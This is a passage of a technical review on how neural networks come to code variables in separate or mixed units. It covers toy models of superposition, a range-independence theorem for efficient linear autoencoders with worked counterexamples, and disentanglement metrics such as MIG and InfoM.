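Averaged over the four datasets that Hsu and colleagues used, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.54. The constraints clearly improved on the ordinary autoencoder but did no better than the β-VAE. In a separate test, *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reported a similar score of 0.52 for the constrained autoencoder. On real image benchmarks, nonnegativity and energy penalties therefore push towards modular units without coming close to full separation.

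The best method restricts each hidden unit to ten learned values and applies unusually strong weight decay. Without the weight decay, its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.95 to 0.69. A weight penalty can therefore contribute a lot to separation even in a network that allows negative activity. The linear theorems do not explain this effect.

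## Superposition when variables outnumber units, 2022 to 2026

The 2022 theorem for mixtures requires at least as many units as sources. Text and images contain so many variables that a layer may not have a unit for each, although most of the variables are absent from any one example. A month before the theorem, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a small network can store more variables than it has hidden dimensions by giving the variables overlapping directions. They called the variables *features* and the arrangement *superposition*. Later theory builds on their model.

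### Storing more features than dimensions

Each input is a list x of *n* feature values. A feature is zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* hidden activities, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = mean of Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the same weights encode and decode. Column w_i of W is the direction of feature *i* in the hidden layer. The *importance* I_i sets how much an error in that feature counts. The ReLU applies only to the output, so hidden activity can be negative. The loss does not penalize activity or weights.

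Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature *i* is

|w_i|² x_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) x_j

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal. The sum is *interference*, which vanishes only if the directions are perpendicular, and *m* dimensions have room for only *m* perpendicular directions. Without the output ReLU, interference always costs more than an extra feature is worth, and the network keeps just the *m* most important features. With the ReLU, negative interference does no harm to an absent feature, because the output is zero anyway.

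For example, two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are exact unless both features are active. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error for two independent yes/no features that are each active with probability *p*. Sharing the dimension gives an error of 2*p*², while storing one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an error of *p*. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.1, for instance, the errors are 0.02 and 0.10. This advantage depends on the ReLU, which recovers 89% of each feature's variance at *p* = 0.1. No linear decoder can recover more than half, however rare the features are.

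Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores the four most important features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the rest are 144 degrees apart. A feature with value 1 therefore adds 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and subtracts 0.81 from the outputs of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative interference. A negative bias can remove the positive interference, but it also weakens the signal, and larger weights make up for this.

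How a network represents a feature depends on the feature's importance as well as its sparsity. In a network with two features and one dimension, the researchers varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. As importance and sparsity changed, the network switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, representing it in the same dimension as the first, and using the whole dimension for it.

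### Features that occur together or exclude each other

In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues grouped features into correlated and anticorrelated sets. In a correlated set, either all the features are active or none are, but their strengths vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, the features in each pair took perpendicular directions, while those in two anticorrelated pairs took opposite directions. Three correlated pairs left too little room for perpendicular directions, so the features in each pair lay side by side. If the features were active often enough, a correlated pair merged into a single direction, which kept their sum and lost their difference. No pairs merged when features were active in less than 5% of examples, and all three merged when features were active in more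 than about 25%.

A small calculation shows why the arrangement depends on how often features occur together. It uses two yes/no features, each active in 10% of examples, and one hidden dimension. The last three columns give the expected squared error.

| Both active | Correlation | Opposite directions | Same direction | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.11 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
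| 1% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

Encoding two features in opposite directions fails only when both are active, because they then cancel. When the features share the same direction, each supplies half of its own output and half of the other's. The outputs are exact when both features are active, but both outputs are one half when only one feature is active.

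### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

In the model so far, rotating all the hidden directions together leaves the output unchanged. Single units therefore have no special status, and a feature has no reason to line up with one. Elhage and colleagues removed this freedom by applying a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. They gave the network five units and ten features of decreasing importance. At each sparsity level they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss:

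| How often each feature is active | Code with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Every unit codes one feature |
| 20% to 50% | Three units code one feature each, and two units share three features |
| 15% | Two units code one feature each, and three units share five features |
| 12% | One unit codes one feature, and four units share six features |
| 5% to 8% | Five units share eight features |
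| 4% or less | Every feature has its own pair of units |

Five units form exactly ten pairs, so the last code has a pair for each of the ten features. Features aligned with units throughout, but all the units were modular only when features were common.

The researchers point out a weakness of this model, which is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful. When they allowed hidden biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the units above zero, where they behave linearly. Without a penalty on activity, such biases do not increase the loss. The researchers therefore trained networks on a task that needs the hidden ReLU, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. Again, each unit coded one feature when features were common, and units shared features when features were rare.

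### The two theories compared

| | Separation theorems | Toy models of superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | At least as many as sources | Fewer than features |
| Reconstruction | Exact | Approximate |
| Decoder | Linear | Linear, then a ReLU |
| Hidden activity | Nonnegative | Any sign, or nonnegative with a hidden ReLU |
| Activity cost | Yes | No |
| Weight cost | Yes | No |

An activity penalty has the same effect in these theories. Elhage and colleagues report that penalizing the absolute hidden activities removes superposition from their toy models. This raises the loss because the network drops the less important features. They also argue that superposition is useful because units are scarce. If the amount of computation depended only on a network's active units, a separate unit for each feature would require no more computation than a shared one, except where interference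 was already harmful. The separation theorems similarly include a penalty on activity and not on the number of units.

Superposition and the 2022 theorem on categories differ most in their predictions for mutually exclusive features. In superposition, such features are the best candidates for sharing a dimension. Under the theorem, mutually exclusive categories get separate units, because there are enough units and activity cannot be negative.

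Rare combinations of features also matter differently in superposition and in the separation theory. Suppose two features never occur together, and then one example in a million contains both. If a network encodes the features in opposite directions, this raises the expected error by two millionths, so a network short of dimensions gains almost nothing by changing its code. In the separation theory, that one example can rule out a more efficient mixed code. When features are strongly correlated, a network short of dimensions may merge their directions, whereas the 2024 theorem on range predicts separate units as long as no corner of the features' joint range is empty.

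### When interference helps

Features that tend to occur together can contribute to each other's reconstruction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call this effect constructive interference and studied it in real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They divided Wikipedia text into about 1.8 million samples and represented each as a list of zeros and ones showing which of the 10,000 most frequent words it contained, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. They then trained an autoencoder, of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, to compress and reconstruct these lists.

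Constructive interference works perfectly if the features vary in at most *m* independent directions, however many features there are, because the network can keep all of those directions. The interference that feature *i* receives then equals (1 − |w_i|²) x_i, the part of its value that its own signal does not supply. Word counts fit within *m* directions only approximately, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU to remove.

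Weight decay favours the constructive solution because it needs smaller weights. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the network keeps only the *m* main directions of variation, the squared weights add up to *m*. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000.

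The researchers first tested this on 12 artificial features that tended to occur with their neighbours in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With 12, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

In the text networks, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The names of the months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance in their occurrence.

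The network relied on context to reconstruct individual words. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the output for "Christmas" was 0.2 instead of 1, and adding words such as "December" raised it. The output for "Beatles" was close to zero when the word appeared alone. In real samples, however, the network recovered more than half of the variance of "Beatles", and the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contained it. When the same surrounding words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

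Most words still needed this filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder reached the researchers' accuracy threshold of 0.5 for only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach it.

These clusters appear compatible with the earlier finding that correlated features prefer perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues let the strengths of correlated features vary independently, so merging two features lost a lot of information, whereas in text a few shared topics account for much of the variation. The months also became perpendicular when the network had enough dimensions, which fits the earlier order of preference. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. Their hidden layer allows negative activity, so the results concern directions and do not predict what single units code.

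### What causes superposition, and which features can be recovered

Shi and colleagues conclude that whether training produces superposition depends on the training objective, the importance of each feature and the shape of its distribution, not on sparsity alone. They cite Scherlis and colleagues, who analyzed a simplified model with independent features and a quadratic objective. In that model, features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their *kurtosis*, which measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, extreme values, exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian. A yes/no feature passes this threshold if it is active in less than about 21% of examples. A uniform source, like those in the 2022 separation experiments, has a kurtosis of only 1.8.

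Units can also become mixed-selective when a network has plenty of them, so mixed selectivity doesn't prove that the network had too few units. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights may put several features on one unit, and that a sparsity penalty or noise can keep them there.

The number of hidden dimensions needed to read the features back depends on the decoder and on how many features are active at once. If at most *k* features are active, a single linear decoder that reads all of them within a fixed error needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as *k*². A decoder that searches for the few active features behind each activity pattern needs a number that grows only in proportion to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor.

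These results describe well-designed encoders, which a trained network may not have. If three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, a ReLU decoder recovers any single active feature exactly. But when all three are equally active, they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

In a trained network the directions are usually unknown. Researchers often estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that reconstructs the activity from a large set of units, called latents, with only a few active at a time. The latents may not match the features even when the reconstruction is accurate. Shi and colleagues describe one such failure, called absorption, which Chanin and colleagues analysed. Suppose feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1, just as the word "short" always begins with S. The sparse autoencoder can reduce its latents'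 total activity by using one latent for feature 1 without feature 2, and another for both together. Reconstruction remains perfect, but the first latent now depends on both features. An example of feature 2 without feature 1 would expose the error, because the second latent would wrongly add feature 1. Absorption can occur even when the two features' directions are perpendicular, so it does not require superposition.

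### Deleting one feature

If features have perpendicular directions, removing all activity along one of them leaves the others intact. Elhage and colleagues point out that this does not work in superposition, even if you know the feature's direction. When two features point in opposite directions, removing activity along one direction erases both. In the regular pentagon, removing one feature's direction reduces the signal of the two neighbouring features to 90% of its former strength and that of the other two to 35%. The remaining activity lies on a single line, where pairs of features point the same way and become hard to tell apart.

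Deleting units has similar side effects. In the network where five units represent ten features, each with its own pair of units, deleting one feature's pair also removes one unit from six other features and leaves only three with both of theirs.

A more selective method would estimate the feature's value with a nonlinear decoder and subtract only that amount along the feature's direction. If only a neighbouring feature in the pentagon is active, the decoder's bias and ReLU set the estimate to zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. The method depends on the decoder's accuracy, so it becomes less reliable when several overlapping features are active.

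*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions just to save space from features that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week. Related features may be harder to separate. In the text networks of Prieto and colleagues, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", so deleting only "December" would still weaken "Christmas".

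Selective removal has partly worked in trained language models. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from a language model's activity, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person inspected the sparse-autoencoder latents that influenced the classifier, and the researchers switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% in the small model Pythia-70M, and from 18.2% to 50.0% in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Switching off the same number of random latents did not improve accuracy. However, the perfect correlation was in the classifier's training data, not in the language models' own training text, so the experiment does not test whether a network trained on perfectly correlated variables would represent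 them separately enough to remove one.

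## The 2024 theorem on range

Gender and profession are correlated in most text, as are many other pairs of variables. The 2022 theorem assumes independent sources, so it does not cover such pairs. In October 2024, Dorrell and colleagues proved a theorem for any finite dataset, whatever its correlations. It compares the activity cost of a shared unit with that of separate units, given the combinations of source values that occur in the data.

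### What one picture can do to the bias

In the invented dataset of 100 pictures, 10 show a cup on the left, 40 a shoe on the left, 50 a shoe on the right, and none a cup on the right. A unit for "cup" has an activity of 1 in 10% of the pictures and a unit for "left" in 50%, so their mean activities add up to 0.6. Replacing the "left" unit with a mixed unit that codes "left" minus "cup" lowers this total to 0.5, because the mixed unit is active only for the 40 shoes on the left and has a mean activity of 0.4. "Left" can still be recovered by adding the activities of the two units.

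Adding one picture of a cup on the right would give the mixed unit an activity of −1 for that picture, so the unit needs a bias of 1. The bias also raises its activity in all the other pictures, which increases its cost from 0.4 to about 2.2. The two separate units need no bias, and their cost barely changes.

The same thing happens with sources that take many values. For two uncorrelated sources that run from −1 to 1, a unit for their sum and two separate units differ only in their squared biases, as in the 2022 proof. The squared biases of the separate units add up to 2. The mixed unit needs a bias of 2 if both sources are at −1 in the same example, which gives a squared bias of 4, and a smaller bias otherwise. Its squared bias is therefore lower than the separate units' total only if enough of the corner where both sources are near −1 is empty to bring its bias below √2, or about 1.41.

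### The inequality

The theorem concerns the linear autoencoder described earlier, which must recover the sources exactly from nonnegative activities while minimizing the sum of its activity and weight penalties. The network receives the sources themselves rather than linear mixtures of them, which can change the result, and it has more units than sources.

Write s̄_j for source *j* with its mean subtracted. A separate unit can code either a source or its negative, and the cheaper choice is the one with the smaller bias. Reverse the sign of a source where necessary, so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best code is then modular if and only if

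(min w·s̄)² + Σ w_j w_k ⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ > Σ (w_j min s̄_j)²

for every mixture w. Here w lists the strengths with which a unit responds to the sources, and w·s̄ is the resulting weighted sum. Each minimum is the lowest value in the dataset, and the angle brackets denote an average over the examples. The sum on the left runs over all pairs of different sources and counts each pair twice.

- The squared minimum on the left is the squared bias of the mixed unit. It depends on which extreme values occur together.
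- The sum on the left contains the covariances of the sources. It is the variance of the mixed unit minus the total variance of the separate units. If two sources rise and fall together, their sum varies more than separate units would, and their difference varies less.
- The right-hand side is the total of the squared biases of the separate units.

The variances of the individual sources do not appear because they contribute equally to both codes. A mixture here means a w with at least two nonzero entries. If only one entry is nonzero, w describes a modular unit and the two sides are equal. Read literally, the printed theorem requires the strict inequality for every w, so no dataset satisfies it.

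If the inequality fails for even one mixture, the best code contains at least one mixed unit.

### Nine combinations

Let two sources each take the values −1, 0 and 1, with all nine combinations equally common. A single unit encoding s₁ + s₂ has a variance of 4/3 and a bias of 2, so its mean squared activity is 4/3 + 4 = 16/3. Two separate units each have a variance of 2/3 and a bias of 1, for a total of 10/3. The next table shows what happens when some combinations are missing and the rest stay equally common.

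| Combinations in the data | Unit for s₁ + s₂ | Two separate units |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 16/3 = 5.33 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Only the four corners | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| All except (−1, −1) | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| All except (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 11/7 = 1.57 | 22/7 = 3.14 |

Removing the five non-corner combinations leaves the order unchanged, but removing a single corner reverses it. With that corner gone, 1 is more common than −1, so the more efficient separate units are those that code −s₁ and −s₂, which are silent when their source is 1.

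In the last row, two changes favour the mixed unit. The lowest value of s₁ + s₂ rises from −2 to −1, so a bias of 1 is enough. The sources are also now negatively correlated, so their sum varies less. For w = (1, 1), the left side of the inequality is 1 − 4/7, or about 0.43, and the right side is 2.

This gives linear mixed selectivity a possible cause unrelated to flexible readouts. Tye and colleagues noted that adding a linear mixed unit does not let a linear readout solve any new task. Such a unit can still save energy if some extreme combinations of the source values do not occur.

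### Why the weight cost does not decide

A unit that encodes s₁ + s₂ cannot replace both separate units, because the sum does not determine either source. Another unit must carry the missing information, which affects the weights. The proof has to show that the weight penalty cannot reverse the result of comparing activities alone.

A source's encoding size is the Euclidean length of the vector that lists how strongly each unit responds to that source. The sum of the squared input weights equals the sum of the squared encoding sizes, so all codes with the same encoding sizes have the same input weight penalty.

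The output weights for a source must recover that source and cancel the others. If the sources' lists are perpendicular, there is nothing to cancel. With two units and the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared output weights must sum to 2. The lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same lengths but are not perpendicular, and the sum rises to 3.13.

A modular code always has perpendicular lists, because each unit responds to only one source. No other code with the same encoding sizes can have a lower weight cost. Some mixed codes, such as the rotated codes in the 2022 examples, have the same weight cost, so the weight cost favours separation but does not guarantee it.

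If the inequality holds for every mixture, splitting each mixed unit into separate units with the same strengths lowers the activity cost without changing the encoding sizes or raising the weight cost. A code with a mixed unit can therefore never be the best one.

If the inequality fails for some mixture, start from the best modular code and add a faint unit with that mixture. In the last row of the table above, begin with separate units for s₁ and s₂ at strength 1. Scale both by √(1 − x), where *x* is a small number, and add a third unit that codes √x (s₁ + s₂). The encoding sizes are still 1. The two costs change as follows:

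| x | Saving in activity cost | Increase in squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.157 | 0.0202 |
| 0.01 | 0.0157 | 0.0002 |

The saving shrinks in proportion to *x*, while the extra weight penalty shrinks in proportion to *x*². For any λ, the saving therefore exceeds the penalty if the mixed unit is faint enough. This is why λ does not appear in the inequality, though it still affects how strongly the best code mixes the sources.

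The argument also explains the condition on the number of units. Dorrell and colleagues point out in *Convex Efficient Coding* that a modular code needs only one unit per source, and that one spare unit is enough to improve on it if the range condition fails.

### The ellipse inside the data

The inequality has to hold for infinitely many mixtures, but a drawing can check them all at once. For two sources, put the squared lowest values and the negative covariance into a table:

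F = [ (min s̄₁)², −⟨s̄₁s̄₂⟩ ; −⟨s̄₁s̄₂⟩, (min s̄₂)² ]

The inequality then becomes

(min w·s̄)² > wᵀFw

Each example can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its mean-subtracted source values. The *convex hull* is the region that a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose. The points *y* that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 form a curve, usually an ellipse. In the direction of a unit-length w, the ellipse extends √(wᵀFw) from the centre, and the left side of the inequality measures how far the data extend along the same line. The best code is modular if the ellipse lies inside the hull, and mixed if any part of it lies outside.

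With all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1, the hull is a square with sides of length 2, and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 inside it. When (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are missing, the hull is a hexagon, and the ellipse reaches (0.80, 0.80) along the diagonal, beyond the edge of the hull at (0.5, 0.5).

An ellipse inside the hull still touches the hull's boundary where each source has its lowest value. In the 2026 paper, Dorrell and colleagues explain that if the ellipse also touches the boundary anywhere else, mixed codes tie with the modular one. Data spread evenly over a disc are an extreme case, because the ellipse coincides with the edge of the disc. Every rotation of the code then has the same loss, as it does for a round Gaussian cloud.

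The drawing also shows how much of the corners can be missing without changing the best code. If two sources are uniform over a square from −1 to 1 with equal triangles cut from its four corners, the means and the covariance are still zero, so the ellipse is still a circle of radius 1. Separate units remain the best code until the cuts turn the square into a regular octagon, which removes about 17% of its area. With larger cuts, part of the circle lies outside the shape, and the best code mixes the sources.

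The hull depends only on which combinations occur, but the ellipse also depends on how often they occur, through the means and covariances. Correlation can therefore decide the outcome when corners are missing. Suppose the data contain only six combinations: the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the points (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1), (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1).

| How common the combinations are | Correlation | Unit for s₁ + s₂ | Two separate units |
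|---|---|---|---|
| All six equally common | 0 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| The two corners 30% each, the rest 10% each | −0.47 | 3.15 | 3.70 |

Both rows have the same hull. The best code is modular in the first row, although two corners are empty, and mixed in the second, where the negative correlation makes the sum vary less.

To test the theorem numerically, Dorrell and colleagues computed the best linear code for two datasets that differed by a single point. When the point was included, the hull enclosed the ellipse and every unit coded one source, but removing the point made some units mixed. They then generated many more datasets and measured the largest angle between any unit's weights and the nearest source axis, which is zero for a modular code. The inequality correctly predicted which datasets gave modular codes. The size of the violation also indicated reasonably well how mixed the code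 was, although the theorem does not imply this. On the same datasets, a measure of the statistical dependence between the sources did not predict the outcome.

### When every corner is present

If the data contain every corner, the best code is modular whatever the correlations, so you do not need to draw the ellipse. The proof uses the fact that the square of a sum of nonnegative numbers is at least the sum of their squares.

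Consider a unit that responds to two sources. When all corners are present, its bias is the sum of the biases that the two sources would need on their own. Its activity is therefore the sum of two nonnegative parts, one for each source:

z = a₁ + a₂,  mean of z² = mean of a₁² + mean of a₂² + 2 × mean of a₁a₂

The first two terms are at least as large as the costs of two separate units. The last term is positive because both parts are at their highest at one of the corners. Correlation can make this term small but cannot make it negative.

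For a numerical example, let two sources each be −1 or 1 equally often, with correlation *r*. The two matching corners, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then each have a frequency of (1 + r)/4, and the two mismatched corners each have a frequency of (1 − r)/4. If *r* is positive, the most tempting mixture is the difference s₁ − s₂, because it hardly varies. Its lowest value is −2, so for w = (1, −1) the inequality is

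4 − 2r > 2,  or  4 > 2 + 2r

This holds for every correlation below 1. The same calculation gives the same result for other mixtures as long as *r* lies strictly between −1 and 1.

| Correlation | Frequency of each mismatched corner | Unit for s₁ − s₂ | Two separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6.00 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 4.40 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 4.02 | 4 |

The second row has the same frequencies as the invented dataset with 45 cups on the left, 45 shoes on the right and five pictures of each other kind. Of the two mismatched corners, (−1, 1) forces the bias up to 2, however rare it is. At the other, (1, −1), both parts of the activity are high together, and the mixed unit's extra cost is eight times the corner's frequency. A rare corner can therefore make the modular code the best one, but only by a narrow margin. At a correlation of 0.99 the difference is half a percent, so training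 favors neither code strongly.

The formal statement of the corollary by Dorrell and colleagues checks the corners two sources at a time, which is not enough with three or more sources. Let s₁ and s₂ be −1 or 1, independently and equally often, and let s₃ be their product. Every pair of sources reaches all four corners, and all the correlations are zero. But the three sources are never all −1 together, so the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is −1 instead of −3. A unit for this sum adds 4 to the loss, and three separate units add 6, so the best code is mixed.

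The corollary is correct as worded in the text accompanying the formula, which requires the data to contain all the extreme corners. This requirement becomes harder to meet as sources are added. Twenty yes/no sources have about a million joint corners, and few datasets will include them all. But the condition is only sufficient, so the inequality may still hold when many corners are empty.

### Sparse yes/no sources

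Dorrell and colleagues make one incorrect remark about the ellipse test. The curve yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 is an ellipse only if wᵀFw is positive for every nonzero w. If wᵀFw is positive for some w and negative for others, the curve is unbounded, so no finite hull can contain it. They conclude that the best code must then be mixed. Their 2025 ICLR version contains the same remark.

Here is a counterexample. Two yes/no sources are each "yes" in 10% of the examples, and both are "yes" in 5%:

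| Source 1 | Source 2 | Frequency | Activity of a unit for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5% | 2 |
| Yes | No | 5% | 1 |
| No | Yes | 5% | 1 |
| No | No | 85% | 0 |

The best code for these data is modular, although by the remark it should be mixed. The squared lowest values are 0.01 and the covariance is 0.04. This makes wᵀFw −0.06 for w = (1, 1) and 0.10 for w = (1, −1), so the curve is unbounded, which is the remark's condition for mixing. The separate units have a penalty of 0.1 each, or 0.2 in total. A unit for the sum has a penalty of 0.3, and a unit for the difference needs a bias of 1 and has a penalty of 1.1. The inequality holds for all other mixtures too, as the corollary requires, because the data contain all four corners.

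The error is in the step from the inequality to the drawing. A negative wᵀFw makes the inequality easier to satisfy, since the squared bias on the other side cannot be negative. The drawing represents the inequality correctly only when the curve is an ellipse.

A formula by Dorrell and colleagues in *Convex Efficient Coding* supports the same conclusion. It gives the change in total cost when a modular code gains a faint mixed unit. This change is proportional to (w·a)² − wᵀFw, where *a* is a point in the hull, so the mixed unit adds cost when wᵀFw is negative.

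This case is probably common. If two yes/no sources are equally rare, the curve is unbounded whenever they occur together more than twice as often as they would by chance. Many pairs of related words in a text meet this condition. Anyone applying the theorem to such sources should use the inequality, because relying on the remark would mean predicting mixing for every such pair, including those with all four corners present.

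### Networks that can afford errors

Rare examples have great influence in the theorem because the network must reproduce every example exactly. Training usually balances accuracy against other penalties, such as energy use, so a trained network may make an error on a rare example if that reduces the energy it uses on common ones.

Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with two sources whose four combinations form the corners of a square. One corner has a probability of 0.01, and the other three are equally likely. With a high penalty on reconstruction errors, the network reproduced all four corners and its code was modular. With a lower penalty, it made an error in reconstruction and its code was mixed, even though the dataset was still range independent.

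A rough calculation shows how much a rare combination of source values can increase a mixed unit's energy use, measured as mean squared activity. Suppose the two sources are yes/no variables and "both yes" occurs in only 1% of the examples. Two separate units use 0.68 in total. A mixed unit that responds to "neither" is active in 33% of the examples and uses 0.33, provided the network can set its activity to zero for "both yes". If the code must be linear, the activity for "both yes" would be −1, so the unit needs a larger bias to keep its activity from going negative, and its energy use rises to 1.98. A network that tolerates errors in the "both yes" examples avoids this sixfold increase.

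How often a corner must occur to matter therefore depends on how heavily training penalises errors compared with activity and weights. In 2026 Dorrell and colleagues derived a version of the ellipse for a linear autoencoder that minimises all three together. Its shape depends on the strengths of the penalties, and calculating it includes a step they solve numerically. On one simulated dataset, the network with weaker penalties separated the sources, while the one with stronger penalties mixed them. As the activity and weight penalties shrink together, the condition approaches the one for exact reconstruction.

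Adding a few examples of a missing combination to a dataset of correlated capabilities may not be enough to make the optimum modular. The theorem guarantees this only if the network also learns to get those examples right.

### Other activity costs and sources with several dimensions

The exact condition applies when the activity cost is the mean squared activity. If the cost instead raises activity to another power greater than one, range independence is still sufficient for a modular optimum, but Dorrell and colleagues do not have a matching necessary condition.

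When the power is exactly one, splitting a mixed unit into separate ones saves no activity, because the mean activity of a linear unit equals its bias and the biases of range-independent sources add up. The researchers therefore allow that some mixed codes may be as good as the modular one. The modular code can still use less activity overall. For the two uniform sources discussed earlier, splitting the two rotated units gives four separate units with the same total activity, 2.83. Merging the two units for each source then lowers the total to 2.00 without changing the encoding sizes.

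Some sources need more than one number, such as a direction on a circle, which has a cosine and a sine. As with one-dimensional sources, if two such sources are range independent, no unit in the best code responds to both. The proof treats a unit's response to each source as a single number and then repeats the one-dimensional argument. The units for one direction may still mix its cosine with its sine.

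An exact condition is harder to find here because the proof compares mixed codes with the best modular one. For a one-dimensional source, that code is a single unit with the smallest possible bias, but for a source with several dimensions, finding the best arrangement of units may be as hard as solving the whole problem.

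## Measuring single-variable coding under correlation

Testing the range theorem in a trained network requires deciding whether its units are modular when the sources are correlated. This is hard because a unit that codes only one source also carries information about every source correlated with it. In the invented dataset, 45 pictures show a cup on the left, 45 a shoe on the right, five a cup on the right and five a shoe on the left. A unit that is active only for cups carries one bit of information about the object. Although its activity does not depend on the side, it also carries 0.53 bits about the side, because a cup is on the left 90% of the time.

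### From the mutual information gap to InfoM

Write I(z; s) for the mutual information between a unit and a source, and H(s) for the entropy of the source, which is its uncertainty in bits. The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the two units that carry the most information about a source. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) gives the formula for two units, of which z₁ should be the more informative:

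MIG = (I(s; z₁) − I(s; z₂)) / H(s)

The score for a whole code is the average over the sources.

The MIG is higher when a single unit codes each source, but a modular code can have several units per source. If two identical units code the same source, the gap is zero, although both units are modular. Whittington and colleagues therefore defined the mutual information ratio (MIR) in 2022. It is high when each unit carries information about only one source, however many units share that source.

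InfoM, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the same property. For each unit, it divides the information about the unit's best source by the total over all sources:

share of unit j = max_i C_ij / Σ_i C_ij,  where C_ij = I(z_j; s_i) / H(s_i)

InfoM = (average share − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here *k* is the number of sources. A unit equally informative about all of them has a share of 1/k, so the second line rescales the share to be 0 for such a unit and 1 for a fully specialised one.

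The next table shows these scores for two codes for the cup and shoe pictures. The modular code has one unit for "cup" and one for "left". The mixed code has one unit for their sum and one for their difference. The last column is a corrected version of InfoM, explained below.

| Data | Code | MIG | InfoM | Conditional InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Modular | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | Mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
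| Correlation 0.8 | Modular | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Correlation 0.8 | Mixed | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

With correlated sources, the MIG ranks the mixed code above the modular one. In the mixed code, the sum unit carries 0.90 bits about each source and the difference unit only 0.10. This gives a wide gap for both sources, and the MIG doesn't account for the same unit being the most informative about both. InfoM correctly ranks the modular code higher, but gives a perfectly modular code a score of 0.31.

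In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on codes they built by hand, so they knew the correct answer in advance. With five or more sources, the MIG of a perfectly modular code fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

The mean correlation coefficient, the most common score in a survey of 62 papers, errs in the other direction, making a mixed code look more modular when the sources are correlated. It pairs each source with one unit and averages the correlations of the pairs. Suppose two units compute s₁ + s₂/2 and s₁/2 + s₂, and the sources have equal variance. With the same mixing, each unit has a correlation of 0.89 with its own source if the sources are independent, and 0.98, nearly the score of a modular code, if the sources have a correlation of 0.8.

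### Conditioning on the other sources

Dorrell and colleagues corrected InfoM by asking what a unit reveals about a source to someone who already knows all the others. Their conditional InfoM uses the same shares and the same rescaling, with a different C:

C_ij = I(z_j; s_i | s_−i) / H(s_i | s_−i)

s_−i denotes all the sources except s_i. The denominator is the uncertainty about s_i that remains once the other sources are known, and the numerator is the part of that uncertainty that the unit removes. In the correlated pictures, knowing the side leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the object. The cup unit removes all of it, so its C for the object is 1. Once the object is known, the unit gives no further information about the side, so its C for the side is 0.

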